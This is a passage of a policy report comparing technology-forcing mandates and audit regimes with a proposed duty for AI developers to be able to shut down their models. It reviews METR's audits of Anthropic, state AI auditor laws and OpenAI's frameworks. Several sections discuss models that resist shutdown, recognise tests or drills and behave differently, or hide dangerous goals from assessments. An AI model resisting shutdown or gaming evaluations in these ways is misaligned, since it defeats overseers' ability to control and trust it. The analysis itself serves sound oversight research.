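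EPA refused a postponement in May 1972, and the companies went to court. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, put the initial burden on the companies to prove that the technology was not available. They did so by a preponderance of the evidence, and EPA failed to offset their case, according to ELR's summary of the decision. EPA had adjusted the test results for improvements it expected, such as fuel with less lead, and used the adjusted results to predict that cars would comply. The court held that EPA had to show that this method was reliable, because EPA had devised it. It sent the case back to the agency instead of ordering a delay.

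The judges also compared the two possible mistakes. Wrongly granting a delay would leave the air somewhat dirtier for a year, while wrongly refusing one might stop a major company from making cars. They noted that if one of the big three companies failed to meet the standard, EPA would probably relax it for all of them, and Ford, which seemed to be ahead of its rivals, would have spent its money for nothing.

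EPA's *Decision of the Administrator on Remand* (April 1973) granted the postponement but set interim limits. The limits were tighter in California, where most new cars would need catalysts to meet them. Carmakers fitted catalysts to most new American cars from the 1975 model year anyway.

Congress and EPA postponed the full standards several more times. The hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980, five years late, and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981, six years late. Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit in 1977, and the original figure returned only in the mid-1990s. Today's cars are 99% cleaner than those of 1970, according to Resilience's *How California’s war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules made everyone’s air cleaner* (2026).

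*Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005) studied how the catalytic converter was developed, and the blog post *Regulator credibility* quotes a summary of its findings. General Motors and Ford invested heavily in research and equipment, which led to the converter of 1975 and the more capable three-way version of 1981. Chrysler may have held back because it doubted that EPA would enforce the law. All three companies faced the same standard, so its wording can't explain the difference.

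The main rival explanation is that others besides Congress contributed to the success. California could set stricter limits than the rest of the country, and Resilience attributes much of the success to the state's early use of that power. EPA also required petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel from 1974, without which the catalysts would have failed. Most of the core technology came from catalyst manufacturers and other companies outside the car industry.

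### Automatic braking for trains

In September 2008 a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The following month Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act, which gave railroads until the end of 2015 to install positive train control on their main passenger lines and on lines carrying the most dangerous chemicals. The system slows or stops a train if the driver isn't operating it safely.

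Versions of it already worked on a few lines, including parts of the route between Washington and Boston, but the industry lacked a version that would work when one company's train ran on another company's track, which happens all over the American network.

By 2015 most railroads were far behind. Several warned that they would stop carrying passengers and hazardous chemicals in January if the deadline stood, because running those trains after that would be illegal. About two months before the deadline, Congress moved it to the end of 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Railroads that met set criteria could have until the end of 2020.

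The second extension was much harder to get. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Background*, a note on the 2015 law, says the extension covered only "certain non-hardware, operational aspects" of the work. So a railroad had to have its equipment in place before it could ask for more time to test the system and connect it with others. The department had to approve the request if the railroad met the criteria, so the railroad knew exactly what it had to do to get the two years.

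Railroads also sent in progress reports every quarter, and the regulator published the results. At the end of 2018, four railroads reported that they had finished, and the rest had applied for more time (Mass Transit, *All railroads make PTC statutory deadline*, 2019). By June 2019 the system was running on 87% of the required route (Federal Railroad Administration, *Next Steps for Positive Train Control Implementation*, 2019). In September 2020 only about 223 miles remained (Federal Railroad Administration, 2020). On 29 December, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration announced that the system was working on all 57,536 required miles. According to Luczak's *100% PTC*, 41 railroads took part, and nearly 100 organisations in all.

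The delay contributed to eight deaths in May 2015, when an Amtrak train derailed on a curve in Philadelphia where the system was not yet working.

Railroads already knew how to stop a train automatically, so the law mostly forced them to install and connect a known technology. The case also doesn't show that the technology was worth its cost. In 2010 the regulator estimated that the system would cost about 20 times its safety benefits. On those figures, Britain's "reasonably practicable" test would not have required it, even with a disproportion factor of 10.

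### Carbon capture at power plants

American law requires the regulator to show that a technology works before basing a power plant's emission limit on it. Harvard EELP (2024), an environmental law programme, explains that under section 111 of the Clean Air Act, EPA must identify the best system of emission reduction that is "adequately demonstrated", taking account of cost, energy needs and other environmental effects. EPA then sets a limit that a plant using that system could meet, though the plant may meet it in some other way.

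In *Essex Chem. Corp. v. Ruckelshaus*, also from 1973, the D.C. Circuit described a demonstrated system as "reasonably reliable, reasonably efficient" and not exorbitantly costly. The system need not be in routine use across the industry, but it can't be purely experimental. In another case that year, the same court said that EPA could look ahead but could not rely on a "crystal ball".

In April 2024 EPA decided that capturing 90% of a plant's carbon dioxide passed this test. Its rule would have applied that standard from 2032 to coal plants due to keep running beyond 2038, and to new gas plants that run most of the time. EPA had some evidence for this, but not much. A Canadian coal unit had used carbon capture since 2014, though it often captured less than planned, and a plant in Texas had captured about 90% of the carbon dioxide from part of its exhaust.

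Opponents and supporters read this record differently. The Iowa Attorney General (2025), writing for a group of states, told EPA that carbon capture "has not been adequately demonstrated yet" and that its cost was unreasonable. Two environmental groups, CATF and NRDC (2025), replied that EPA had been right in 2024 and was now inventing a stricter test to repeal the rule.

EPA had changed sides by then. EPA (2025) proposed to repeal all greenhouse gas standards for fossil-fuel plants or, as an alternative, only some of them, including those based on carbon capture. On 14 September 2026 its Administrator, Lee Zeldin, signed a partial repeal, according to EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants*. NRDC's *Cheat Sheet on the EPA’s Repeal of Power Plant Carbon Emissions*, written before the signing, cites news reports that the partial repeal would be based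 on doubts about carbon capture. EPA also proposed to repeal the rest of the rule by withdrawing the finding that supports it, and held a hearing on that proposal in October.

No plant ever had to capture any carbon under the rule, so its failure is weak evidence about whether the industry could have met the standard. The 2024 presidential election is the obvious alternative explanation. E&E News' *EPA revoking Biden’s climate limits for power plants* notes that the first Trump administration had already repealed a similar Obama-era rule. A company that expected another repeal had little reason to start building. The main deadline was almost eight years away, with two presidential elections in between.

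### Child abuse images in encrypted messages

Section 121 of Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* resembles a best-efforts shutdown duty more closely than the American rules do. It lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a company to use "best endeavours to develop or source" technology that finds child sexual abuse material on its service, including in private messages. Ofcom can also order a company to use an existing tool, but only if Ofcom or a body it appoints has accredited the tool as accurate enough.

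The Act makes the vague phrase quite concrete. Before issuing an order, Ofcom must get a report from an expert, warn the company and hear its reply. The order must then list the steps the company must take, with a reasonable period for each that reflects the company's size and how far the technology has developed. Ofcom has to review the company's compliance before the last of these periods ends. It can then issue a further order with different steps, without another expert report or warning. An inspector can check whether a company took a listed step, which avoids much of the trouble the Federal Trade Commission had with "reasonable" security. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

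The dispute is about services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and the recipient can read a message. The company can't search messages it can't read, so the search would have to run on the user's phone before the message is sent. This method is called client-side scanning. Supporters argue that it is the only way to find the material on encrypted services. Security researchers and privacy campaigners reply that scanning on the device breaks the promise of encryption, according to Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*. Apple announced such a system in 2021 and shelved it the next year after criticism.

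The Act gives privacy and freedom of expression less protection when the tool doesn't exist yet. Both are on the list of matters Ofcom must consider before ordering a company to use an accredited tool, but neither is on the list for an order to develop a tool, though Ofcom must still obey human rights law. A company could therefore spend years developing a tool before anyone had to decide whether it should be used.

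Ofcom has moved slowly. Its consultation on accuracy standards closed in March 2025 with over 800 responses, 782 of them from a campaign in support of encryption. In February 2026 Ofcom (2026) reported that this part of the law was still "not active". It published its advice and final guidance in May. Under the guidance, Ofcom will consider in every case whether compliance is technically feasible, according to A&O Shearman's *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety* (2026). Ofcom acknowledges in *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) that the Act doesn't require this. A strict reading of technical feasibility would defeat the purpose of an order to develop something new, but a company can usually carry out research steps even if nobody knows whether they will succeed.

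The UK government published its *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* on 4 September 2026. Martin reports that Ofcom had announced no accredited tool by mid-November. Ofcom had also said that the Act gives it no power to regulate devices, but it left open the possibility of client-side scanning under section 121. Ofcom could now begin the process of ordering the development of technology, because such an order needs published standards but not an accredited tool. The delay in the three years since the Act became law comes partly from the procedure Parliament wrote and partly from a political dispute, as well as from the technology.

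### How the mandates compare

| | Car exhausts | Train control | Carbon capture | Finding abuse material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology at the start | Catalysts known, but not durable in cars | Working on a few lines, but not across companies | A few plants, none in the US treating its whole exhaust | No agreed method that leaves encryption intact |
| Original deadline | 1975 models; 1976 for nitrogen oxides | End of 2015 | 2032 for 90% capture | None in the Act; each order sets its own |
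| Extra time | Several postponements, to 1980 and 1981 | To 2018, then 2020 on strict conditions | None; EPA began to repeal the rule instead | Ofcom can change the steps after a review |
| Reporting | EPA hearings and assessments; an outside study | Quarterly progress reports | State plans and emissions data, had the rule taken effect | Compliance review for each order; yearly report by Ofcom |
| Outcome | 90% cuts in two pollutants, five and six years late; 99% cleaner cars today | All 57,536 miles, five years late | No plant had to comply | No accredited tool announced by November 2026 |
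| Main rival explanation | California's rules, unleaded fuel and outside suppliers | The technology largely existed | A change of government | Slow procedure and opposition to scanning |

Both successes had a target that an inspector could measure. EPA measured grams of pollutant per mile on a standard test, and the rail regulator certified each system and counted the miles. In 1972 an appeals court sent back America's airbag mandate, which dates from 1969, because the government had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough for tests to give consistent results. Britain's standards for abuse material measure how accurately a tool detects it, but not how much the tool weakens encryption, which the two sides dispute.

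It also helped that someone other than the regulated companies could supply the technology. In the early 1960s California decided to require exhaust controls once it had approved two devices. The carmakers said they could not have theirs ready before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices, all from independent manufacturers, and the carmakers soon found they could fit their own to the 1966 models. Five years later the US Justice Department accused the carmakers of agreeing among themselves to hold back pollution controls. They settled without admitting it.

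A threat works only if companies believe it. Suppose that research costs a company *R* and raises its chance of meeting the deadline by *q*. Missing the deadline would cost it *L*, unless the government gives way, which has a probability of *w*. On money alone, the research is worth doing if

*q* × (1 − *w*) × *L* > *R*.

If the research costs $500 million and raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, and a ban on sales would cost $10 billion, the company should invest as long as it thinks the chance of a reprieve is below 75%. If it thinks the chance is 90%, the research would save it only $200 million on average, so it should wait. The chance of a reprieve also rises when every company fails together, because no government wants to close a whole industry. The judges had seen this problem in Ford's position, and the railroads benefited from it in 2015.

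The government therefore needs a way to grant more time without cancelling the rule. The 2018 rail extension did this best, because a railroad had to finish the part of the work it controlled before it could get more time for the rest. California's interim car limits did something similar by putting catalysts on the road a year before the rest of the country needed them. If the government's only choices are to close an industry or drop the requirement, companies can guess that it will drop the requirement.

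### Whether the conditions hold for shutdown

For a halt on the developer's own systems, most of these conditions are met or could be. The target is a number of minutes. OpenAI's 35-second halt would make it hard for a rival to prove, as the carmakers did in 1973, that the technology is not available. Cloud companies and other engineers could supply much of what a slower developer lacks. A firm deadline would probably work, and it might not need to be far off.

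A model that resists being halted is different, because there is no target to meet. Even an established test can fail if the product detects it. In 2015 the EPA revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run cleanly only during it. On the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the difference by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. A frontier model might deceive a test without anyone having programmed it to, and there is no safe equivalent of a road test for a model that might do great harm if it ignored an order to stop.

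Outside suppliers are also scarcer. An independent firm could buy a car and attach a device to it, but research on stopping the most capable models requires access that only their developers can give. A law could require developers to grant access, but a supplier would still want to know that someone would buy the result. One way to provide that assurance would be to adapt California's two-device rule, so that the duty to install a safeguard began automatically once two independent teams had shown that it works. Nobody would have to guess the date in advance, and developers could not delay it by declining to do the research themselves. The state would still need a valid test of whether the safeguard works.

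A requirement's credibility depends mostly on the penalty. A $1 million fine would not make a developer change its plans, but losing the right to sell its next model would. Officials might hesitate to carry out that threat if many businesses relied on the company, just as Congress hesitated over the trains. The threat is easier to believe before a model's release, when no customer depends on that model yet.

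Granting time is riskier than it was for cars. Each year's delay there meant another year of somewhat dirtier exhaust, whereas a developer with an extra year could train a much more capable model that it can't stop. An extension clause for shutdown could borrow the rail conditions and add a freeze:

*The regulator may give a developer up to 12 more months to meet the ten-minute limit if the developer has installed every measure already available and reports its progress each quarter. During that time the developer shall not train a more capable model.*

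Without the last sentence, the developer would have little reason to hurry. With it, the extension is close to requiring proof before permission.

### The mandates that nobody celebrates

People who favour firm rules usually cite the catalytic converter, which is famous because it worked, while less successful mandates get much less attention. Airbags did not become compulsory in all new American cars until the 1998 models, almost 30 years after the government first proposed them. Gerard and Lave compare that mandate with the Clean Air Act and conclude that how a government implements such a rule strongly affects whether the technology develops and spreads. In 1990 California required 2% of the cars that large carmakers sold there in 1998 to produce no emissions. The batteries were not good enough, and in 1996 the state dropped the requirement for 1998 to 2002. Electric cars arrived in large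 numbers only decades later.

A fuel mandate failed more completely. In 2007 Congress set rising targets for cellulosic biofuel, which producers make from wood, grass and crop waste, including 500 million gallons for 2012. EPA cut that year's target to less than 9 million gallons, and producers made about 20,000. Oil refiners and importers, who bought the fuel but did not make it, had to pay for the shortfall. In January 2013 a court threw out even the reduced target, partly because the rule would punish refiners for other companies' failure. A shutdown duty that depended on chip makers or foreign data centres could fail in the same way if only the developer faced the penalty.

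Legislators tend to require things that engineers have told them are nearly possible, so even a complete list of mandates, including those that failed, would overstate the chance of forcing a technology that is far off. Carmakers already knew about catalysts in 1970, and railroads had seen a train stop automatically by 2008. The deadlines got them to put known ideas into production. These cases are much weaker evidence that a deadline would produce a way to stop a model that resists, because researchers don't yet agree on what a working method would look like.

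## Can outsiders check what developers report?

Until researchers agree on what a working safeguard looks like, a regulator has to rely largely on what developers report about their attempts. Those reports are of little use if they are false, or if they are true but uninformative about safety. Independent audits are the usual remedy for false reports, but companies typically choose and pay their own auditors. The best evidence on how much this conflict of interest matters comes from an experiment with factories in western India.

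### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and sends a report to the state regulator. With the regulator's help, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement for two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

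Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly put 233 plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than a proper audit cost.
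3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, the fund paid auditors more if their readings matched the repeat readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, most of them only just, but the repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new ones, so the improvement did not come merely from better auditors.

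About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Almost all of the fall came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to how the regulator penalized plants. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. More accurate reports therefore seem to have changed a plant's behavior only when a severe penalty was likely.

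The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had an effect of their own. The old rules required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years, stopped a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator disqualify auditors for false reports, yet false reporting was routine.

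### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleanly only during the official emissions test, so better auditors would not have exposed the company. The laboratories measured the exhaust correctly. A second laboratory that repeated the test, as the engineers repeated tests in Gujarat, would have got the same misleading result.

Engineers at West Virginia University found the problem by measuring cars' emissions on ordinary roads. In a 2014 study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, they fitted portable instruments to two Volkswagens and a BMW. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so road conditions alone could not explain the Volkswagens' high emissions.

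For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical faults for its diesel cars' high emissions. It admitted cheating on emissions tests in September 2015 because regulators had made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. In 2017 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

An outside check on a frontier developer can therefore fail in two ways. The auditor may have a reason to please the developer, as in Gujarat, or the test may poorly predict how the model behaves in use, as with Volkswagen's cars. New state laws mainly address the first problem.

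### How the new state laws treat auditors

Governor Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates the "independent verification organizations" that, under Newsom's later order, might confirm whether a kill switch works. Its full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating these verifiers and the procedures for suspending them. Applicants propose their own tests and methods. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

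A verifier can accept market-rate payment from the developer it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The developer must not control the verifier. But SB 813 does not require developers to hire one.

The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors themselves. From 2029, auditors must join a state register before selling or carrying out the AI audits the law covers, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove the auditor from the register. Auditors must not have interests that would compromise their independence, and they can't seek or accept a job with a client while auditing it. An earlier version would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but the summary of the final law does not mention this. Without such a ban, an auditor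 who hopes to work for the client later has a reason to be lenient during the audit.

Only Illinois will require audits, and from 2028 each large frontier developer there must hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with the state's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. Under the Illinois General Assembly's Act, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies.

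The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials also receive the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer can still withhold passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

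| | Gujarat experiment | California SB 813 | Illinois audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company have an audit? | Yes | No | Yes, every year |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The researchers, at random | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays? | A central fund, at a flat rate | The developer, at market rates | The developer |
| Can pay depend on the work? | Yes, on its accuracy | Not on the result | Not on the result |
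| Does anyone repeat the auditor's checks? | Yes, a random 20% | The law does not require it | The law does not require it |
| Who is entitled to the full findings? | The plant and the regulator | The law does not specify | The developer |

None of the three laws assigns auditors, pays them from a common fund or requires anyone to repeat their work. They rely on qualifications, independence rules and the threat of removal, much as Gujarat did before the experiment. A ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't help much if a developer can hire a more lenient auditor the following year. The pressure on AI auditors could be greater than in Gujarat, because there are so few large frontier developers that an auditor who loses one client might lose much of its income.

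There are also reasons to expect audits of frontier developers to be more reliable than Gujarat's. Gujarat's regulator thought the audits so unreliable that it barely read them, whereas researchers, journalists and rival companies will study a frontier developer's published audit. A well-known auditor also has more to lose from a false report than a small firm that sells cheap, cursory audits.

Illinois could adopt much of the Gujarat system by amending its Act. The state can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running the scheme, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, point out. It could use similar fees to pay auditors that it chose itself, and hire a second team to repeat some of their tests without warning. If the second team repeats each test with a probability of 20%, and an auditor has falsified *k* of them, the chance that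 the team repeats at least one falsified test is

1 − 0.8^*k*.

That is 67% for five falsified tests and 89% for ten. Assigning auditors at random would be harder than it was in Gujarat, because few people are qualified to examine a frontier model and a developer has good reason to care who sees its secrets. The state could let a developer object to an auditor on security grounds without letting it choose the replacement.

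### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

No developer has yet had an audit under the Illinois law. The most detailed published checks so far are the nonprofit METR's voluntary reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its models.

The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. Anthropic acknowledged that METR's questions had revealed a misunderstanding among its staff about how training might affect a model's written reasoning, and that this had sped up some changes in its practices.

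METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. The reviewers read five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and judged that publishing them would add little to public understanding of the risk. They also got answers to more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers revealed problems that Anthropic's report had left out. An automated scan of the tasks used in training had failed to run on 4% of them, though people at Anthropic gave those tasks a basic check. There were also flaws in an experiment that probably made the model look more capable of carrying out hidden tasks than it was. Learning of these flaws made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to suspect undetected errors in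 Anthropic's other experiments.

METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It disagreed mainly about the alignment tests, because the model might have recognised that it was being tested. METR also knew of some mildly misaligned behaviour that these tests had missed. It therefore said it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from such an assessment.

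A second review that spring was more critical. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) looked at whether Opus 4.6 could do scientific research without people, an ability that might speed up the development of dangerous technology. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the most sceptical option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 had chosen it, the survey would not have shown whether they thought the chance was 1% or 49%.

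Five employees did not choose that answer at first. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly, so in its original review METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct this. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that included METR's own tests of the model.

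These reviews had limits that a mandatory audit might not share. For the research review, METR saw only summaries of the conversations with the five employees. It didn't assess the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, or whether Anthropic was right to leave out other internal evidence. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the review, but it didn't do so or remove anything.

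Both times, METR was partly reassured because people had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks or months without a major incident. Even an auditor with full access wouldn't have that evidence yet when an official has to decide whether a developer may release a model.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to confidential information and more editorial independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than in earlier reviews. METR could test models that the companies used internally and read the models' written reasoning. The companies decided which confidential evidence METR could publish but had no control over the rest of the text, according to METR's announcement in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* (2026). All four took part voluntarily, and METR thinks the whole industry should adopt periodic outside assessments of this kind.

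Outside investigators may also depend financially on developers. The news article *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 worth of free access to one of its models for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The model came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. An investigator that depends on free access can't easily continue if the company withdraws it, though the free access is not evidence of bias. A central fund like Gujarat's could pay for such access, but only the developer can supply the model.

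A right to demand a review also achieves nothing until someone uses it. The blogger Zvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have ordered an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

### Which incidents a developer has to report

Real incidents can reveal how a model behaves outside tests, just as the road test revealed how Volkswagen's cars behaved outside the lab. But a regulator hears about an incident only if the developer notices it and it meets the law's definition.

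The reporting duty in the EU AI Act covers only "serious incidents". Article 3 limits these to an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

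A model that ignores a stop order for an hour but harms nobody would therefore not count. A model that broke into another company's servers and copied its data would count if this qualified as serious harm to property, or if the data were personal and the intrusion breached people's rights. The definition concerns AI systems, meaning products that people use, so a provider could also dispute whether it covers a model still in testing.

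The EU's voluntary Code of Practice is clearer on hacking. A company that has signed its safety chapter must send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of the model's weights. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death.

A short deadline doesn't help if the developer is slow to notice the incident. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin only when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. A developer would not have breached that deadline while it was unaware of the AI agents that Newsom's order described as "undetected for months." A developer with poor monitoring may thus have fewer incidents to report than a careful one. Illinois partly makes up for this by letting the public report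 incidents, so a victim could alert the state first, but officials don't have to review those reports.

Anthropic's disclosures include a failure that none of these definitions clearly covers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the system that should have recorded suspicious messages was also off during those chats. Anthropic later had another model search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the models, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

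The public learned of this because Anthropic included it in a risk report. Such reports are a slow way to disclose a failure. The August 2026 report covered events only up to 15 July, and Anthropic's policy allows up to six months between reports, so the public might not learn of a failure on 16 July for about seven months.

### Three claims an audit may support

An auditor can confirm that a developer followed a procedure, that a test result is accurate, or that a safeguard works. Each claim needs different evidence. A reader told only that a developer "passed its audit" may assume the auditor confirmed all three.

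| Claim | Example for the shutdown duty | What the auditor needs | Can an auditor confirm it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer followed its procedure | It ran a shutdown drill every three months, as its framework promised | Records and interviews | Yes |
| The test result is accurate | The drill halted the models in 35 seconds | Its own clock, and the right to repeat the drill | Yes, on the developer's own systems |
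| The safeguard works | Every copy would stop in a real emergency | A test that predicts how the model would behave in an emergency | Not for a model that may resist |

Anthropic's employee survey shows that outsiders may be able to check what a developer did without being able to confirm its conclusion about a model. An auditor could have confirmed that the company carried out the survey, and METR found that the reported result was slightly wrong. But even a correct count could not have shown that the model was unable to replace a researcher, because the answers were too vague and staff may be poor judges of what a new model can do.

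The Illinois audits mostly cover procedure. Auditors check whether a developer has followed the law's disclosure rules and its own framework. If the developer has promised in that framework to run a drill every three months, the auditor will check that the drills took place, and may also check the timings as part of its work on internal controls. But the Act does not require the auditor to decide whether the model would stop in an emergency.

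Unannounced repeat tests, like those in Gujarat, would help with the accuracy of results. They would not help much with the last claim if the model can recognise a drill. Suppose that an inspector thinks there is a probability *p* that a model would obey a stop order in a real emergency. An obedient model always passes the drill, and a model that would resist in an emergency passes with probability *d*. After one pass, the probability that the model is obedient is

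*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*).

If the inspector starts at 50%, the result depends almost entirely on *d*:

| Chance that a resistant model passes the drill | Probability that the model is obedient, after it passes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 100% | 50% |

In the last row, the inspector learns nothing from the drill, even if the developer ran it properly and an honest auditor timed it to the second. When no valid test exists, nobody knows *d*, so the auditor can't tell which row applies.

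Researchers might eventually estimate *d* by training models to resist shutdown and then checking how many of them the drill catches. This would check the drill much as road tests checked Volkswagen's laboratory results. Some doubt would remain, because a model trained to resist may behave differently from one that learned to by accident.

Until then, auditors can be most useful on the last claim by stating plainly that the evidence doesn't settle it. METR's reviews are a good model. For each of the developer's main claims, METR separately grades how clear the evidence is, how good the reasoning is and how far it agrees, and it allows "uncertain" as an answer. A law could require every auditor to do the same, so that readers don't mistake a finding about paperwork for a finding about safety.

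Under California's SB 813, an audit that meets the state's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, but it doesn't decide the case. The effect of an "uncertain" finding would depend on what else the law requires. If a developer had to show that it could shut down its model, as California's November plan proposes, the finding would count against the developer. Under the Illinois Act, the same developer could receive a clean audit if it had followed its own framework and met the disclosure rules.

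## What regulators did with these duties in 2026

No law required an audit of OpenAI's safety framework in 2026, so the first public check came from the Midas Project, the watchdog group that published Gallagher's essay. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and the group accused OpenAI of breaking it at least three times during the year. OpenAI denied this, and there is no public sign that the accusations led to a penalty under SB 53. California sued OpenAI in November, but the caption of its complaint cited two much older laws.

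### The watchdog's case under SB 53

The February accusation was about whether OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's main policy on severe risks, required safeguards against misalignment in GPT-5.3-Codex on the basis of a "High" cybersecurity rating alone. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the safety report OpenAI released with the model required these safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

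OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked this autonomy. The Midas Project objected that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped the rankings for autonomous work, and that the company should have settled the meaning before release.

A court would have had to choose between the two readings. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract clause against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 contains no such rule. Judges are also wary of fining anyone for violating unclear wording. Both points favour developers who write vaguely. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but it would not confirm or deny an investigation.

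In May OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is now its framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU's Code of Practice. The earlier Preparedness Framework remains company policy. Breaching it no longer clearly violates SB 53, though making a misleading statement about it might still do so.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, calls OpenAI's newer framework a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to stop further development once a model reaches "critical" capability in certain fields, and it also covers models that only staff use. The newer framework omits that commitment and mostly covers released models. The promise closest to a shutdown duty is therefore in the older document, which California would find harder to enforce.

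The September accusations concerned the new framework's risk tiers, which run from one to three. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. It published ratings under the Preparedness Framework instead. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) rates all three GPT-5.6 models "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity.

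The Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, which the newer framework defines partly as the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Capital.ro reports that OpenAI's documentation for Astra does describe real-time monitoring for misaligned behaviour. The Midas Project replies that without a published tier, outsiders can't tell whether these measures are the ones OpenAI's own rules require.

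Parts of the framework help each side. OpenAI commits to estimating risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and most of the loss-of-control tiers "remain exploratory". It hasn't yet written any tiers for harmful manipulation. But it says, without those qualifications, that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting a risk and documents the results for each model. SB 53 separately requires a published summary of such assessments.

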